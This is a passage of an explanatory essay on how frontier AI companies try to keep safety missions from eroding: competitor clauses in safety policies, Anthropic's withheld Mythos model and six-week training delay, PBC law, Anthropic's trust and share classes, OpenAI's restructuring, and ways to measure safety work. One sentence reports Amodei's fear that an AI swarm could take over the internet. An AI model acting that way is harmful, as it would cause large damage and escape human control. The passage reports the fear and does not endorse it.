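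OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That is looser than OpenAI's clause because it sets no conditions.

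When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it gave a reason that applies to all three companies. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before keeping it had caused any of the harm it feared.

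Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible rules with being tied to the mast. The comparison works better as a defence of the old rule, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and a company might make a binding promise for the same reason. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

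Anthropic kept some commitments about competitors. They apply once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Whether it has to wait depends on its lead and on how careful its rivals are:

| | Every rival at that level has strong safeguards | At least one does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | It delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The same, for as long as the lead lasts |
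| **The race is close** | It delays until it matches its rivals' safeguards | It makes no commitment to delay |

The bottom right-hand corner matters most. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unlikely, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about every rival to be in the bottom left. In the most dangerous situation, a close race with a careless competitor, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and said it would strongly consider doing so. The July version was still in force on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

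Judging each company's risk separately is also a problem. Suppose four companies each plan a release that would add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave three-quarters of the added danger in place. If all four go ahead for that reason, together they add eight points, an outcome none of them would have chosen.

Anthropic has responded by publishing more of its reasoning. Every three to six months it now issues a risk report that has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic relies on the argument about rivals, it must also describe what it has done to get governments to act. The reports make the company more open, and outside reviewers have begun to examine them, but unlike the original promise, a report can't delay a launch.

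### Mythos Preview and other models held back

Companies sometimes hold models back. The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but decided not to release to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free usage. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

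The danger seems to have been at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice.

It is hard to say whether the restriction cost Anthropic any revenue. Its revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, although the public couldn't use its best model for most of the second quarter. Revenue might have risen more if Anthropic had released the model earlier. On the other hand, saying that a model is too dangerous to sell also tells customers that it is powerful. The organisations in Project Glasswing were likely buyers who got to try the model first, and Anthropic could use scarce computing power for models it was already selling.

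Epoch AI's estimate also suggests that the delay may have done Anthropic little competitive harm, because a company that is seven months ahead of the trend in some ability can wait two months without falling behind it. The restriction may still have been sincere, and it probably gave defenders a valuable head start. But because caution and commercial interest may have coincided, Mythos is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if they conflicted.

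Anthropic probably gave up more earlier, in the summer of 2022, when it had a working version of Claude and chose not to release it, partly because it didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won the consumer market, which it still leads. The decision is good evidence of Anthropic's restraint when it was small. It also supports the company's later view that one developer can't do much by waiting, since Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by only a few months.

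OpenAI has held models back too. It tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2025 it postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Altman said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because it couldn't take the weights back once they were published. It released the model in August. The delay fits the logic of iterative deployment, because OpenAI was more careful with a release it couldn't reverse.

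### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that holding back individual models was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of the same kind could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

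Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argues that nobody would have known what to do with the time in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are good enough to learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

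Like OpenAI in its case for iterative deployment, Amodei argues that people learn how to make AI safe by studying real models, one step at a time. He adds that the steps have to be far enough apart for the learning to happen, and a count of launches can't show whether they are. A company that released half as many models and studied each for twice as long would look slower on that count but might be making more progress on its mission.

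His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs help from governments, partly because some coordination between competitors could break the law.

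Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for coordinated pacing. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve its lead, and Amodei himself says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that it would not sacrifice commercial advantage. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since a plan that leaves no company worse off is more likely to succeed, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to let someone else set the pace.

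Anthropic still opposed slowing down alone. Downes (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had said a pause by one company would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as taking the same position.

### Six weeks

Five weeks after filing that prospectus, Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes the company's voluntary steps and proposes laws that would require similar steps of everyone. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment,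 meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying the release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The reassignment may matter more than the six-week delay because it reduces the company's ability to catch up later.

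None of Anthropic's written commitments obviously required the delay, so it is better evidence of restraint than compliance with a rule would be. It is also the closest the company has come to answering critics who say it never risks its place at the frontier. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

The sacrifice has limits. In a TechCrunch passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. He also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself will try a wait of 14 days, about a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for everyone else. Its researchers can use that time to study the new model before it contributes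 to the next one.

Investors did not seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is a gain of roughly $120 billion if the company was worth about as much beforehand as at the end of its first day of trading. By comparison, if the next model would have raised revenue by a fifth from its third-quarter level, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in sales.

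The movement in the shares does not show that investors reward caution. Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which alone could have moved the shares. Investors may also have thought the delay was too short to matter, or welcomed better protection against theft of the company's most valuable asset. They would probably have reacted differently to a year's delay.

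Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. This weakens the usual argument against waiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, stresses this point because a company in the lead also makes its competitors hurry. If Anthropic could keep much of its good influence from second place, a longer delay would hurt its mission less than the company has often implied.

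Amodei still regards stopping AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The company's willingness to hold back will be tested sooner, in January, when it decides whether its security and alignment work is good enough to begin training. It has said it will extend the delay if not. If a rival has released a better model by then, the extension will harm Anthropic far more than the first six weeks did.

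## Legal duties and ownership rules meant to protect the mission

If Anthropic extends its training delay in January and a rival has pulled ahead by then, its shareholders will probably lose money. Company law determines whether directors may accept that loss, and whether they would depends a good deal on who appointed them. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual arrangements for both directors' legal duties and their appointment. Most of these arrangements allow directors to put the mission first but don't require it.

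### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company have traditionally had a duty to maximize value for stockholders. This duty still leaves them some freedom in daily business, because courts rarely second-guess directors who believe that a safety test or a donation will pay off in the long run.

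Directors' duty to stockholders matters more when they openly put something else first. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist had adopted to protect its public-spirited culture. The duty also matters when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth.

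The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* replaces this duty with a requirement that a PBC's directors balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

Suppose Tern, the invented AI company, has decided to sell itself for cash. One bidder offers $60 billion and plans to close the safety team, while another offers $50 billion and promises to keep it. If Tern is an ordinary company, its directors have to take the $60 billion. If it is a public benefit corporation (PBC), they can take the lower offer for the sake of the mission, but they can also take the higher one, and a court would probably accept either choice.

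The test for directors is lenient. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest for this purpose. If a director without a conflict gets the balance wrong, the law doesn't treat this as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

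Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. The statute gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against directors for neglecting the public benefit, so a person harmed by one of Tern's models would have to rely on other laws, such as those on product liability.

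A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The law doesn't require the company to publish the report or have it audited by an outsider, though the company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can.

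Of the three routes to mission drift, PBC status affects only incentives, by giving directors less reason to fear a lawsuit if they give up profit. It doesn't change the incentives from bonuses or shares, stop a board from confusing revenue with the mission, or protect the company against competition.

### Who votes at Anthropic

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel". It has five classes of shares:

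| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
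| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share was to grow to a majority over time or as the company raised money. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

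This makes the trust independent of shareholders. It also gives some protection against drift through hiring, because a thousand new salespeople at Anthropic wouldn't change who the trustees are. But a small group that picks its own successors can drift too. The founders were involved in choosing the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

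When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the trust had four members and one vacancy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general. Its members could probably tell whether management was hiding something, but they might struggle to judge whether a test for dangerous behaviour was any good.

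The founders control nearly everything else that shareholders vote on, including the other three board seats. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast their 50.1% of the vote. If they can't reach a majority, their votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The founders' share expires when fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share expires, shareholders would elect the board in three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An investor would therefore need several years to replace the directors.

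The founders' vote protects Anthropic from a hostile takeover and from investors who want faster growth, but not from the founders themselves. If four of them come to equate Anthropic's success with humanity's benefit, no shareholder can outvote them, and only the trust's directors could object.

The trust doesn't have the final say, however. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to a provision that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found no such mechanism in the certificate in force in early October 2026 and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust after the share sale if the employees join them. The employees'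 special shares, which carry votes on certain protections, seem to give employees the deciding vote when the founders and the trust disagree.

That choice is sensible in some ways, because employees know more about the models than outside shareholders do, and many of them joined for the mission. But employees also tend to own shares, so the people who can help overrule the financially disinterested trustees have a good deal of money at stake.

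### When the trust wants to wait and the founders do not

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would add $500 million a week to its revenue, and plans to release it in three weeks. The trustees have read the safety test results and want to delay the release by 12 weeks, which would cost $6 billion in sales, but all seven founders want to go ahead.

The trustees can't order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They can only advise and choose directors. Under Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board.

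The board could still instruct the chief executive to wait if four of its seven directors agreed. Suppose the three directors chosen by the founders vote to release the model. The other four owe their duties to the company and don't have to do what the trustees want. If one of them finds the safety tests convincing and votes for release, the model goes ahead by four votes to three.

The trustees can remove that director and elect someone else, but while the seat is empty the board is split three to three. As of early October, the chief executive could break ties, according to loops. If that rule still applies, the release goes ahead. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats comes with an extra approval requirement. If the trustees need six weeks to find a replacement, the public will have been using the model for three weeks when the new director arrives.

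If they find one in two weeks, the new board votes four to three for the delay. The founders can't reverse this with their 50.1% vote, which doesn't cover the trust's seats. They could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. They could also threaten to resign, but if leaving Anthropic also meant leaving their joint company, their controlling share would expire after 90 days and the trust would be stronger than before.

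A shareholder might sue the board over the lost $6 billion. If the board had released the model, another shareholder might have sued it for neglecting humanity. Both would probably lose, as long as the directors had studied the question and had no conflict of interest.

The trustees' power is therefore real but slow. It is poorly suited to stopping a launch three weeks away, and better suited to choosing directors who are willing to say no to the founders, long before any dispute. The trust wasn't using this power fully in the autumn of 2026. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. That left the trust with only three of the board's six directors, and Amodei would have broken any tie.

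### OpenAI as a charity and as a capped-profit company

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice. It began as a non-profit with no shareholders. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, so $10 million could become $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Later investors had lower caps.

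Capping the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment would hardly have affected decisions unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. But extremal Goodhart suggests that this is when profit and the mission are most likely to diverge. Once their returns reached the cap, those investors would have gained nothing from higher profits.

The non-profit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules were stricter than public benefit corporation (PBC) law, under which a director can own many shares and still count as disinterested.

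In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had also made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the charter gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

This promise is the only arrangement described here that is aimed directly at competition. If Tern and Skua had both made it sincerely, the one behind would help the leader instead of hurrying to catch up. But the company that is behind decides whether its rival is close enough, is safe enough and shares its values. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so each company would have an excuse to call the other unsuitable. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause.

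### Four days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, and they didn't answer to Microsoft or any other investor. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

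Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, although people often describe the episode as a defeat of safety by money. The exact causes are still disputed. Employees also had several reasons to support Altman. The crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but many of them just thought the board had behaved badly and explained itself poorly.

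The episode is better evidence of who held power than of anyone's motives. OpenAI's structure gave investors no legal control over the directors, but the company's value lay in employees who could quit. A board in that position can dismiss a chief executive only if enough of the staff will accept it. A board appointed by Anthropic's trust would face the same limit, whatever rights the trust's shares carried.

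Other critics worry that such boards have too much power. Fortune (2026) quotes one of them, Fried, who compares OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company owned by Unilever. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that Unilever couldn't easily remove. In Fried's view, its directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much it cost Unilever. Boycotts followed a political dispute in July 2021, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, and Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. Unilever's failed bid for part of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline also contributed to that fall.

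Anyone who wants directors to protect a mission from investors has to accept that investors may lose money. But Fried has a point about accountability, since directors whom nobody can remove may also pursue the wrong goal, or pursue the right one incompetently. In OpenAI's case, people with no formal vote were able to force directors out.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and so could challenge the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October, and the attorneys general agreed not to object, on certain conditions.

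The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation owned 26% of the company at the restructuring, which removed the caps on investors' returns. On safety and security matters, the conditions of the restructuring require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

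That last condition is much stronger than PBC law. A director at Tern may give up $10 billion for safety, but an OpenAI director who faces a safety question isn't supposed to consider the money at all. But someone has to decide what counts as a safety question, and directors can easily treat a launch date as a commercial matter once the standard tests are complete.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds, a power set out in the California agreement. This power is more direct than anything Anthropic's trust has, because the committee doesn't have to replace a director first. In the hypothetical dispute above, it could block the release before launch day. OpenAI's management makes the first decision, though, so the committee has to be willing to overrule it.

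Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that these conditions protect the mission better than the earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mostly have given out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

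The foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI. If it still held 26% when OpenAI was worth $852 billion, its stake was worth about $220 billion, which it can spend on good causes. The restructuring blocks one source of financial incentive by preventing investors from appointing or removing directors, but directors who care about those causes still have a respectable reason to want a higher share price. The conditions don't address competition, except by allowing the safety committee to ignore it.

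Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He argued that its leaders had used his donations to a charity to build a business that enriched them. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It does suggest that donors can't be relied on to protect a mission, because they have to notice in time that the organization is departing from it, and a donor with the means to sue may, like Musk, be a competitor.

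### Google DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind has no legal structure that protects its mission from its owner. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and later spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry extra votes.

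Alphabet's structure blocks some outside pressure. Page and Brin could let DeepMind hold back a model for a year, and other shareholders couldn't outvote them. But no one has a duty to make them consider the mission, and no trustee or foundation can appoint directors who will. Google put its old motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News points out that the words weren't legally binding. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons.

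A company can also give up a legal commitment. In 2023, xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. It had dropped that status by May 2024, but the public learned this only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. Meanwhile, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. He later sold xAI to SpaceX, another of his companies.

Delaware also makes it fairly easy to give up PBC status. Since 2020, a PBC there can generally become an ordinary company with the approval of its board and a simple majority of its shares, so the status lasts only as long as the people who control those votes want to keep it. At Anthropic, directors elected by the trust would normally have to agree to the change, which is a less obvious way the trust protects the mission. xAI had no such body, so its PBC status gave little protection against any of the three routes once its owner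 no longer wanted that status.

Safe Superintelligence has tried to protect its mission by having no products. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, founded it in June 2024 with two colleagues. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that this would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors nonetheless valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no revenue.

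Having no sales or users removes the measures that cause most of the trouble at other companies. Nobody at the company can mistake monthly sales for progress or earn a bonus for returning users. But investors still expect a return eventually, and they may judge the company by how fast its research seems to advance, which is a worse measure of safety than sales are of usefulness. The company also competes with every other frontier company to build superintelligence first. And without users, it can't discover the rare faults that OpenAI hopes to find through iterative deployment. In November 2025 Sutskever said the company might release its AI gradually, partly because he thought people needed to see powerful AI to take it seriously.

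### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven controlling founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million shares. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, each founder's stake was worth about $21 billion, so each would give away $17 billion and keep a little over $4 billion. Anthropic's own gift of about 5% of its stock to a Public Benefit Fund comes to 846.8 million shares, worth $75 billion at the same price.

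The pledges reduce what a founder personally gains from putting revenue first. If a delayed launch cuts the share price by 5%, a founder's holding loses about $1.1 billion, but only about $210 million of that is from the part she intends to keep. She may still want a high share price for her charities' sake, since they would lose about $850 million. The Public Benefit Fund creates the same incentive on a larger scale, since a 5% fall would cost it almost $3.8 billion.

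The founders' special share helps here because its votes don't depend on how much stock they own, so they don't have to delay giving to keep their votes. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep control. They could weaken the incentive further by selling early and giving away the cash, so that the charities no longer depended on Anthropic's share price.

### Have the rules changed any decisions?

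Many experts regard these structures as untested. Few public benefit corporations are publicly traded. ABC News names the glasses company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. A glasses company can sell good glasses and donate some without much conflict between profit and purpose. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the test comes when the public benefit is expensive, and she expects competition, including from China, to put pressure on the companies' safeguards.

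Anthropic has already made decisions that cost it money or could have. It refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of billions in revenue, and it delayed its next model by six weeks. PBC status gave its directors legal cover for both decisions. But directors of an ordinary company could have defended them too, by arguing that its reputation for caution is good for business or that a theft of its models would be ruinous. We can't tell whether the law made any difference, since the founders wanted to make these decisions anyway.

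There is also no public case in which the trust overruled management. The trust may be weak, it may agree with the founders, or the founders may avoid proposing anything it would reject. Outsiders can't tell which without more evidence, such as minutes of the trust's meetings or a record of its advice and whether management followed it.

OpenAI provides clearer evidence, because its management announced a plan and then changed it. The December 2024 plan would have removed the non-profit's control of the business, but five months later OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. Civic groups and former employees had also campaigned against the plan, but the attorneys general were the ones who could have taken OpenAI to court. A legal rule seems to have changed a major decision because somebody outside the company could enforce it.

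By that standard, Anthropic's arrangements have a gap. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company but depend on it for most of what they know, and no outsider except stockholders has standing to enforce the balance that PBC law requires. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI are elected politicians with thousands of other matters to handle and no particular expertise in AI. Even so, a similar agreement with a public authority would make Anthropic's promises harder to abandon.

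### What public shareholders add

The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November got very little say in how it is run. According to the prospectus, they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Limited voting power for shareholders is becoming more common, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, have even fewer voting rights than a member of the public with one share. Their contracts to supply chips and computing power probably give them more influence than a vote would.

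The listing made it much easier to sue. Shareholders now need $2 million of stock between them to bring a case over the balance of interests, down from about $19 billion when Anthropic was private and worth $965 billion. A small fund or a few dozen early employees who have left could hold that much, and a group of critics could buy it simply to bring a case. They would face the same lenient test as anyone else, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents even if it fails. Investors who want more profit can use the same rule and are likely to have better lawyers.

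Shareholders can also sell. A falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the wealth of its staff, who can now follow the price all day, whereas the company's valuation changed only every few months when it was private. Directors may be legally free to ignore the share price, but the employees who can help the founders overrule the trust will find it harder to ignore.

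In return, Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts and disclose its main risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. This should make its statements about safety more accurate, but it may also make them more guarded, because a company that promises less is less likely to be sued. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic already plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in its prospectus, so that it sounds more like a normal company. Investors who believed the prospectus could be unpleasantly surprised by a long delay.

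## Attempts to measure progress on the mission directly

Anthropic's new shareholders will get audited accounts but no audited figures for its progress on its mission. A public benefit corporation has to report on its public benefit, but experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures this. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's public benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results.

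An AI company can measure its work on safety by inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are the money, computing power and staff it gives to safety. They are the easiest of the three to count and the furthest from the mission. Outputs are the papers, tests and safeguards that result, and outcomes are the incidents and risks that remain.

### Money, computing power and staff

OpenAI made the best-known promise about inputs. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

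Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research.

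OpenAI's 20% computing promise was also smaller than it sounded. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If OpenAI meant 20% of its 2023 capacity, keeping the promise would have taken about 2% of its 2025 capacity. OpenAI never published a method for calculating the 20%, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise.

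OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. The team had six or seven people and had worked since September 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization, moved the staff to other teams and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The team mostly did communication, so its closure is weak evidence of how much technical safety research OpenAI does.

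OpenAI's explanation for disbanding Superalignment could be right. A company where every engineer thinks about safety may be safer than one that leaves it to a separate department. But Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model suggests a reason to keep a separate team, since people who also have product deadlines tend to neglect work that nobody can measure. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has spread its safety work across all its teams or cut it.

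No frontier AI company appears to regularly publish the share of its spending, computing power or staff that goes to safety, and the available figures are incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on the long-term safety of AGI there had fallen from about 30 to 16. Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote that month that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling overall, but growth rates alone don't show the team's size. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety and security in November 2026, which is a large number for this field, but the share of staff can't be calculated without totals from before and after the move.

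Even a company that wanted to publish the share of its research spending that goes to safety would have trouble defining it. Suppose Tern spends $10 billion a year on research and development. Researchers who work only on catastrophic risks cost $300 million, or 3%. Filters, monitoring and security cost another $700 million, which would bring the share to 10%. Training models to be honest and follow instructions costs another $1.5 billion, which would bring it to 25%. That training makes models safer, but Tern would pay for it anyway because customers want it.

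If investors or regulators rewarded a high share, Tern could raise its share from 3% to 25% without doing any more safety work. It could also waste real money, because a team that has to use a fifth of the company's computing power by December will find experiments to run, whether or not they are worth running.

### Papers and benchmarks

Published research is easier for outsiders to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, or slightly less than one per company per month. Many were about improving the human feedback that developers use in training, which also makes chatbots more pleasant to use. Few or none were about some approaches with less commercial value, such as designing systems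 to be safe from the start.

Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition and included Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release and gave less attention to what happened afterwards.

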